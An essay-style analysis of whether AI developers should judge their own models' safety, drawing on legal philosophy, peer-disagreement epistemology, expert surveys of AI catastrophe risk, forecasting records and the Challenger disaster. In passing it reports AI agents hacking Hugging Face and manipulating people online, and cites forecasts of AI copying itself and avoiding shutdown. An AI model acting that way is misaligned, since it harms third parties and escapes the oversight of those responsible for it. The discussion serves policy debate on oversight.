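Under an old legal maxim, no one should be judge in their own cause. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, quotes Thomas Hobbes, who gave two reasons for it. People tend to act for their own benefit, so they judge their own disputes poorly. Even if one party were a perfectly good judge, it would be unfair to let that party decide and not the other. Only the first reason depends on evidence that companies judge themselves too kindly. By the second, if a developer may settle a dispute about its own model because it is sure of the answer, its critics can claim the same right, since many of them are just as sure.

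Vermeule thinks the maxim is a "misleading half-truth." American legislators set their own pay, judges rule on cases about judges' salaries, and government agencies decide cases they brought under rules they wrote. He argues that lawmakers often have good reasons to allow this, and a developer could appeal to several of them.

A reviewer can be useful without being impartial, which matters because sometimes no impartial reviewer exists. A government may want its own companies to win the AI race, rivals would profit from a delay, and critics have reputations to defend. But if a model needs the approval of both its developer and a reviewer with different interests, the bias of one alone isn't enough to get a dangerous model released.

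An impartial judge may also cost too much. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, each player judges whether the balls hit to her side are in or out, and referees appear only for the final rounds. This is a fair model for AI, where outsiders can't examine every minor update but could examine the most capable new systems. Vermeule adds that players make more self-serving calls as a match nears its end, when they have less reason to keep their opponent's goodwill. Developers that believed they were close to winning the race might do the same.

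A better argument for letting developers judge their own safety is that their staff know the model better than anyone else. The Supreme Court accepted a similar combination of roles in *Withrow v. Larkin*, allowing a state medical board to investigate doctors, bring charges against them and then decide the cases, partly because complex government depends on such arrangements. The staff's expertise is a good reason for them to run the tests and write the safety argument, but someone else can still judge whether the argument succeeds. Federal law divides the work similarly inside agencies, where the staff who prosecute a case generally can't also decide it, although the heads of the agency can do both.

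Vermeule's point about independence should worry supporters of review most. The American founders let legislators set their own pay partly because anyone else who controlled their pay could have used it to control them. A government with the power to block any AI model could demand changes that had nothing to do with safety, such as more flattering answers about the government. That risk is a reason to limit binding review to specified dangers and to let developers appeal.

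Vermeule concludes that citing the maxim is never enough, because one also has to ask whether a conflict of interest is avoidable and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. For AI developers, the answers depend on facts that the maxim doesn't supply. Their conflict is at least partly avoidable, and a few weeks' delay usually does little harm compared with a catastrophe.

### Whether peers owe each other an answer

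The duty discussed so far is owed to people at risk, whatever they believe. Peter (2012), in *The Procedural Epistemic Value of Deliberation*, argues that peers who disagree sometimes also have a duty to take each other's claims seriously and consider revising their own beliefs. According to this accountability thesis, the duty comes partly from their relationship as peers and not only from the evidence.

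Peter distinguishes between counsel and command. A doctor who advises you to stop smoking is offering counsel, because your reason to stop lies in the facts about smoking. If you are standing on someone's foot and she tells you to get off, that is a command, and her right to demand it is itself a reason to move. Most philosophers think all reasons for belief are like counsel. Peter thinks the reason a peer's disagreement gives you is partly like a command, and suggests three conditions for treating a peer properly: you recognize her as an equal, explain your beliefs to her, and respond to what she says. A developer that kept its safety evidence secret and ignored objections would fail the last two.

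However, this thesis is of little use against a confident developer. Peter accepts that there would be no case for the thesis if people could rationally give a peer's opinion no weight. A developer that rejects step 3 on those grounds can therefore reject Peter's thesis too.

Chaturvedi and Kashyap (2026), in *Conciliation without Command*, attack the thesis from the opposite side. They accept that peers should often conciliate but deny that a peer's claim is anything like a command. In one example, a logician called Gargi has a credence of 0.9 that a conclusion follows from its premises. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes her right only half the time but leaves her feeling sure. She should move to 0.5, just as she should if an equally good logician had a credence of 0.1. They argue that a drug can't demand anything of her, so the reason in both cases must be the evidence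 that she is unreliable. They add that you should give weight to the view of a peer who has died or who never knew what you thought, although such a peer can't hold you to account.

These examples are persuasive, and they remove the thesis as a route to outside review, since a developer can respond to evidence in private.

Chaturvedi and Kashyap allow for a different kind of duty, based on work by the philosopher Will Fleisher. People who join a shared inquiry, such as researchers in the same field, may accept obligations to one another by doing so. Each may then have "the right to be answered, not merely considered." Frontier developers publish safety research and present their tests as science, so perhaps they owe other researchers answers to serious objections. But answering an objection requires much less than opening the company's records to the person who made it. A company could also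 escape the duty by publishing nothing, which would leave everyone worse off. The duty to people at risk has neither weakness, since a developer can't escape it by keeping quiet.

### What disagreement adds

If developers owe the public a justification because they put people at risk, they would seem to owe it even if every expert agreed with them. A drug company has to test a new drug and submit the results even when nobody suspects the drug is harmful. On this view, the philosophy of disagreement adds nothing to the case for review, which could begin with the risk.

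The unilateralist's curse does depend on disagreement, because it arises only when some of the parties who could act want to and others don't. If all five developers want to go ahead and only outsiders object, the curse is no argument against them, unless the group that could act also includes people who could have become developers and chose not to.

Expert disagreement also affects what the public can rely on. When experts agree that a system is safe, a member of the public who can't assess the evidence can reasonably take their word for it. But if the developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 percent and an equally qualified group puts it at 20 percent, she has no good reason to prefer the developer's figure. The steadfast arguments don't help her, because they depend on private evidence or on a correct reading of the tests, neither of which she can check. Even if the developer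 is fully entitled to its confidence, that confidence can't reassure anyone else. An external review could reassure her if she had reason to trust the reviewers.

Outsiders can't examine every risk that companies impose, so disagreement is also a practical guide to which risks need review. Persistent objections from qualified people are a reasonable sign that a risk may be too large for a company to approve alone. Disagreement has a similar role in Matheson's principle of moral caution, but there it indicates when the developer should doubt itself, whereas here the developer can remain certain. The sign is imperfect, since a rival could pay for objections to a harmless product and experts could all overlook the same danger. A developer without critics would therefore still owe the public a justification.

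## How far AI experts disagree, and what that shows

Published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity range from effectively zero, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) cites both. Most fields have a few outliers, so two extreme opinions show little. Whether the disagreement should trouble a developer depends on how other experts' opinions are spread and why they differ.

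### Two groups that argued for eight weeks

From June through October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar reports that 169 people took part. Some were experts on dangers such as AI and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They had incentives to forecast well and to persuade one another.

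AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent on average, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, Hadshar gives 12 percent for the experts and 2.13 percent for the superforecasters. The two groups' views hardly converged. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about equally well on near-term questions, so their later records don't show which group to believe.

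Perhaps the participants had too little time, since AI was one topic among many, and some of them may never have encountered the arguments before. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven members of the "concerned" group were all domain experts. They had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity.

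Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

The median estimates moved only slightly, from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent for the skeptics and from 25 percent to 20 percent for the concerned group. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to outside events, saying that policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

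The researchers found moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement came from misunderstanding or lack of effort, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 percent.

Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own forecasts, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from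 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The concerned participants and the skeptics did disagree about the longer run, specifically how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. But the two groups gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

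The two groups reached these forecasts from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

This study is good evidence about why people disagree, but it can't show how many people hold each opinion, because the researchers chose participants because they disagreed. The opinions within each group also may not have been independent. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

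### Larger surveys and who answers them

The largest survey from the same period is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. The 1,321 who answered one question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to build AI that can outperform people at every task, reports that in answer to another question, about such AI, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

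Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey for its links to effective altruism. Grace and colleagues did check for participation bias, and a very different sample suggests how large that bias can get. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people at an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times that of the AI researchers. The audience's choice to attend explains only some of the gap, because the wording was also slightly different and more than two years had passed.

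Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (10 percent) replied. He asked about beliefs instead of probabilities. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because someone can think a 20 percent estimate of catastrophe is far too high and still consider a 1 percent chance far too dangerous.

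Field found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that we can control and always turn off, and they expect it to have no goals of its own. People in the other see future AI as an agent that may resist control. The least concerned respondents also knew least about the research on these dangers. Among all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

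The correlation between knowing the arguments and being worried doesn't show that skeptics would change their minds if they read more, because people who are already worried are more likely to study the subject. The skeptics in the eight-week study read a great deal without becoming much more worried. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so each side can point to something the other doesn't know.

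For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10 percent or more if companies and governments carried on as usual.

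That sounds far more alarming than the tournament's results, but a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The researchers could track 826 of the people they invited, and 163 of those (20 percent) took part. Other participants nominated themselves. The experts rated only the risks they specialized in, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than the average expert.

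The most recent estimates of catastrophic risk come from a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about major harm from May and June 2026. The table compares some of these answers with the earlier estimates.

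| Who answered | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
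| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 70% |

The Delphi figure is a mean and the others are medians. The panel's 2 percent and 10 percent cannot be combined into a single figure without the probability of rapid progress. The institute instead asked what share of panelists would eventually say that progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23 percent, according to a corrected passage quoted under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

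Superforecasters are now slightly more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters, and they expect some AI abilities to arrive sooner. The institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The earlier pattern, in which specialists were more worried than generalists, therefore no longer holds for nearer-term questions.

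The remaining disagreement is mostly about the worst outcomes. The Delphi experts broadly agreed that AI would do substantial harm but differed sharply on how likely catastrophe was. Forecasters in the 2026 panel disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity could die.

Many experts are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half came from the uncertainty each expert expressed. A developer that is certain its critics are wrong is therefore more confident than most experts who share its view.

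### What people inside the companies think

The most safety-minded companies may have few developers who put the risk close to zero. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

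These people are closer to the concerned group than to the skeptics. Averaging Amodei's estimate with a critic's 20 percent would barely change it. For Anthropic at least, the argument that disagreement should lower a developer's confidence can't depend on a difference between its leaders' and its critics' general views of AI.

But a safety judgment is about a particular system, and none of these surveys asked whether a named model was safe to release. A chief executive can believe that AI as a whole carries a 10 percent risk and also that the next model adds almost nothing to it. If the 10 percent were spread evenly over 100 major releases, each would carry a risk of about 0.1 percent. But the risk is probably concentrated in a few of the most capable systems, and a company and its critics may disagree about which ones. Nobody has measured that disagreement, although it is the one that matters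 most for outside review.

### Facts, forecasts, values and the burden of proof

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement by using three AI models to analyze Lex Fridman podcast interviews released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They then compared the argument of every optimist about existential risk with that of every pessimist, and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs.

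For each contradiction, the models looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the others were resolved. About 40 percent of these were about causes, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Another 26 percent were about forecasts and 11 percent were about values. Only 19 percent were about present facts, although facts made up 39 percent of all the premises.

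LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how likely people are to prevent it. LeCun expects AI's abilities to grow gradually and thinks people will develop countermeasures along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that extinction allows no second chance, and that permanent control would require enormously complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug.

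The host of one podcast chose its guests, so they aren't a representative sample of experts. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check didn't cover how the models classified the disagreements. Still, Koçak and colleagues used very different methods from the 2023 study and reached a similar result, that the dispute is mainly about what will happen and why.

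The conciliatory argument applies differently to each kind of dispute. When people disagree about a fact, such as how often a model disobeyed its instructions in a test, they usually don't need to average their estimates, because the developer can show them the records.

Conciliation has most to offer on forecasts and beliefs about causes. These are matters of credence, no one can look up the answer, and they account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements on the podcast. The obstacle is the one in Elga's example of Ann and Beth. A skeptic who distrusts all long theoretical arguments may decide that people who rely on them aren't his peers. But he would need an independent reason to think his own way of forecasting works better, and the tournament's near-term results don't provide one.

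This argument is harder to apply to disputes about values. Weatherson denies that another person's moral view is a reason to change what you do, and even people who disagree with him may find it odd to average the view that you have a duty with the view that you don't. But there is less disagreement here than you would expect from the numbers. One skeptic in the 2023 study wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying is 1 percent or 25 percent, because both are "too damn high," the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

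Conciliation also doesn't resolve disagreements about the burden of proof. Two people might agree that a system has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, but one thinks the company must show it is safe before going ahead, while the other thinks critics must show it is dangerous before anyone interferes. Yampolskiy, who demands a guarantee, and LeCun, who trusts gradual correction, disagree partly about this. The podcast analysis probably understates such disputes, because the researchers classified conclusions about how dangerous AI is, not about who should have to prove what.

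Any argument that the developer bears this burden has to rest on moral caution or on what the developer owes the people at risk. The Delphi experts offer some support for this. Saeri and colleagues asked them who was responsible for dealing with each of 24 risks, and for nearly all 24 they gave the highest ratings to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. But a view about who should deal with a risk is moral as well as factual, and the study didn't ask the panel which remedies would work.

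### Whether expert opinion is in disarray

Matheson describes a field in which no view dominates as being in disarray. That fairly describes expert opinion on the size of the risk, since even the broad survey of AI researchers found a wide spread. In that survey, 38 percent of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more, and 62 percent put it lower. This split is just outside the range that Cosker-Rowland counts as substantial division.

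Experts are close to a partial consensus that the risk is large enough to take seriously, despite a few dissenters such as LeCun. Most of Field's respondents wanted researchers to be concerned. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 2 percent chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity this century even if progress is slow. Many of the 2023 skeptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Even 0.12 percent of eight billion lives is nearly 10 million.

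Low response rates are the best reason to doubt this. If nine in ten of the people Field contacted didn't reply, perhaps most of them thought the subject was silly. But superforecasters, who weren't selected for an interest in AI, also gave risk estimates well above what people tolerate from other technologies.

So the experts as a group don't support a developer who calls the danger negligible or critics who put it at 20 percent. Matheson's principle concerns whether a particular release would be reckless, and the closest survey questions are about policy in general. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That puts slowing down well within the mainstream. But a researcher might want the whole industry to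 slow down without thinking that any one release is wrong, and "slowing or stopping" covers policies as different as a month's delay and a permanent ban.

### Opinions to be combined

On the conciliatory view, a confident developer should combine these risk estimates with its own. The combined estimate would usually be well above the skeptics' estimates, which would give the developer more reason to accept review.

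A combined estimate depends heavily on whose estimates it includes. The AI researchers' estimates combine to a median of 5 percent, and the Harvard audience's to about 50 percent. The figures also measure different things, so averaging them would not give a meaningful estimate. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50 percent, which Klainerman also cites, has no stated deadline, whereas Williams's 70 percent covers three years and assumes that nobody intervenes.

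A company could also combine opinions this way without giving outsiders access. Combining opinions supports outside review only if the opinions are about the company's own system and come from people who have seen the evidence on it. The Delphi study suggests a way to collect them. Reviewers from different camps could give separate estimates for the same outcome and deadline, read one another's reasons, and revise their estimates.

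### A sign of an immature field

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recommend that people judge the arguments for themselves rather than average experts' opinions. They take the disagreement as a sign that nobody understands the technology well. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of the danger and Yann LeCun dismisses it. Experts in a mature engineering field don't usually disagree this much about how a machine works.

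Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding them, because they grow the systems by training. In other fields, immaturity is often reassuring, since people who don't understand atoms can't build an atomic bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation in AI to physicists arguing about the basics of their field while setting off larger and larger explosions.

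Their comparison with the Manhattan Project is less convincing. They say that practically all its scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. But those scientists would have been agreeing about what happens if people use a weapon, and AI experts would presumably agree about a comparable case. The 2023 study also suggests that the field's immaturity explains only part of the disagreement. How soon AI will surpass people and what goals it will have are technical questions, but better engineering wouldn't settle how well governments will respond.

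If the field is immature, a developer's confidence is worth little, which supports an outside check. But the reviewers would belong to the same field, so their approval would mean only that they had found nothing wrong with methods that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want much more than review, and think engineers in this position probably shouldn't be allowed to continue. Someone who agrees that the field is immature but would let the work continue could still ask reviewers to presume that a system is unsafe, and to approve it only if the developer can explain why it will behave well outside its tests.

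### Numbers too poorly grounded to guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the path of an asteroid from the laws of motion. Neither method works for extinction from AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgment about an unprecedented event. Shendruk similarly objects that the Anthropic researcher's figure of more than 10 percent sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it.

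This criticism is mostly right about precision. The evidence gives forecasters no basis for choosing 20 percent over 12. But the criticism also applies to low estimates. If an estimate of 20 percent is too poorly grounded to justify restricting a company, then one of 0.12 percent is too poorly grounded to reassure the people the company puts at risk. People can also warn of a danger without giving a number. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

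This view supports outside review of things that can be checked, such as whether a model helps novices make weapons, whether its safeguards withstand attack and whether the company reports its accidents. It gives less support to blocking a release because of a general estimate of doom. The skeptics of 2023 might welcome that, since they said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The METR question was one of the few that mattered to both sides, and an outside evaluator would have to answer it. The expected effect was small, but a review that found such abilities would have surprised the skeptics most.

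### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

Part of the trouble is that one number has to express both what experts know and how much they don't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes separating the two. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three sides, one in three is a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one.

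Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would have experts give three numbers that add up to 1:

- C, how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe
- N, how strongly it supports there being no catastrophe
- I, how much they don't know

For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He calls C the Belief in a catastrophe and 1 − N its Plausibility, which includes everything the evidence doesn't rule out. The ordinary probability is C / (C + N), which depends only on the evidence that exists.

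Applied to the 2023 study, this produces a surprise. Lohn shows that both groups could have started with exactly the same Belief in a catastrophe:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, neither group has much evidence that a catastrophe will happen. The skeptics think they have good evidence that it won't, while the concerned group thinks almost nobody knows anything. Lohn doesn't claim the participants believed this. He thinks it's more likely that the concerned group's C was higher and the skeptics' N was higher, but nobody asked them the questions that would show it.

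The method has serious limits, most of which Lohn acknowledges. Experts may be no better at estimating the strength of evidence than at estimating probabilities, and they have had less practice. Different rules for combining their answers can also give very different results. In one of his examples, two experts are 15 percent and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the remainder of each answer represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32. If it represents certainty of safety, their combined Belief is about 0.03 or 0.04, depending on the rule.

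Lohn suggests that policymakers ask two questions, which are more useful than the arithmetic: how strong is the evidence that a risk will occur, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? An outside reviewer could ask the second question of a developer that estimates a 0.1 percent risk. If one developer had extensive evidence of safety and another had only failed to find evidence of danger, both could report that probability, but the second developer would have much less to show the reviewer.

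## Whether outsiders add anything to a developer's own judgment

A developer's staff built the system and have watched it work for months. If they also judge its risks better than anyone else, an outside review will take time and, at best, confirm what they already knew. There is some evidence on whether they do, because developers and outsiders have both made predictions about AI, and reviewers have examined a few safety judgments in detail.

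### Who predicted AI progress best

Developers have a good record of predicting the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who assumed that what they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

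Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

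Executives can see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so they ought to predict progress well. But they have a commercial reason to say it will be fast. An executive who always predicted fast progress to please investors would have scored well over these 18 months without any special insight.

The 2022 persuasion tournament provides a longer record, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters roughly tied overall, but the experts did better on AI. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in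 July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6 percent likely and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

So people who know a field well can have an advantage in predicting it. But the institute also found that the median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. The improvement was about one standard deviation, roughly enough to move an average participant ahead of 84 percent of the others. This is some reason to think outsiders can improve a judgment even when they know less, because people's mistakes partly cancel out when their judgments are combined. Still, the median forecast did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

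### Why that record may not carry over to safety

In the tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. A good record of predicting AI progress therefore can't show that a developer's low estimate of the danger is right, or that a critic's high one is.

Forecasters get much better feedback about capabilities than about catastrophes. A company that predicts its next model's score on a coding test finds out within months whether it was right, and can correct its methods. Nobody has been able to do this for catastrophes. The company can also influence the score by spending more on training if progress is slow. But whether the finished model causes a disaster depends partly on hackers, customers and governments, whom the company knows no better than many outsiders do.

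Safety is also harder to measure. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for finding out whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behavior, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. A developer may therefore have more data than anyone else and still not know how to interpret it.

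A survey analyzed by Epoch AI, a research group, is consistent with this. The 421 participants predicted how AI would develop during 2025, and their median forecasts for two demanding tests were almost exactly right. They did less well on risk, giving only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. This is weak evidence, because things with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often, and the participants correctly expected OpenAI to raise two other ratings. OpenAI also set the ratings itself, so the participants were predicting a developer's judgment of the danger rather than the danger itself.

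Accidents with AI agents are a more direct test. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, mentions that hundreds of OpenAI's agents recently hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Presumably neither company expected this when it started the agents. Outsiders had warned of such behavior in general terms, but giving a general warning is much easier than predicting a particular incident.

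### Engineers and managers at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

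At one meeting, Feynman asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of the main engines. Two of the engineers answered about 1 in 200 and the third 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000.

In 2011 NASA analysts re-estimated the risk using 30 years of experience. They concluded that the early shuttle flights, including Challenger's last, had each carried about a 1 in 10 chance of disaster. By the end of the program, after many improvements, the risk was about 1 in 90 per flight. By these estimates, the managers had underestimated the early risk by a factor of about 10,000, and the engineers by a factor of about 10.

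The range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground, had come closer with a cruder method. He looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew and that a crewed vehicle was bound to be more reliable. They knew far more than he did about the shuttle, but their knowledge seems to have given them reasons to ignore the record.

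Managers had also misread a warning. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and because those shuttles returned safely, the managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. Feynman compared this to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its model repeatedly broke small rules in testing without doing serious harm.

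The Challenger disaster is a better argument for listening to engineers than for listening to outsiders. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. Their own managers overruled them after NASA objected. Everyone in that dispute worked for the program in some way, and their positions in it divided them. Feynman, an outside investigator, was still useful because he could ask the engineers for their estimates and publish them.

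The Challenger case became famous because NASA's managers were badly wrong, so it can't show how often managers are wrong. No one knows whether the people who run AI companies are more optimistic than their researchers to a similar degree. But a reviewer could find out by asking staff for separate, written estimates of the risk, as Feynman did.

### How an interest changes what people believe

Experiments can separate the effect of having a stake in the outcome from the effect of knowing more. In the 1990s the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave students identical case materials from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the injured man sued the driver for $100,000. Each student played one of the two men. Before bargaining, they guessed what a judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for guessing well. Students playing the injured man guessed about $14,500 more on average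 than those playing the driver.

The students had no reason to exaggerate in their guesses, since that would have cost them the bonus. Their role seems to have changed how they understood the evidence. In a later experiment, 6 percent of pairs failed to settle when they read the papers before learning which side they were on, compared with 28 percent when they knew their side from the start.

A developer's staff know which answer their employer hopes for before they see any test results, so being sincere does little to protect them from bias toward that answer.

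But outsiders may not be the only remedy. Babcock and colleagues also asked some students to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining, and failures to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. A company could require its safety team to write the strongest argument it can against release. The students had very little at stake, though, and people whose careers and shares depend on a release may find it harder to take the exercise seriously.

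Outsiders can also become biased toward the company that hires them. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged whether ambiguous accounts followed the rules. The auditors were 30 percent more likely to approve the accounts when they imagined working for the company than when they imagined working for an outside investor, though none of them worked for either. Hiring an outside reviewer may therefore remove less bias than it appears to.

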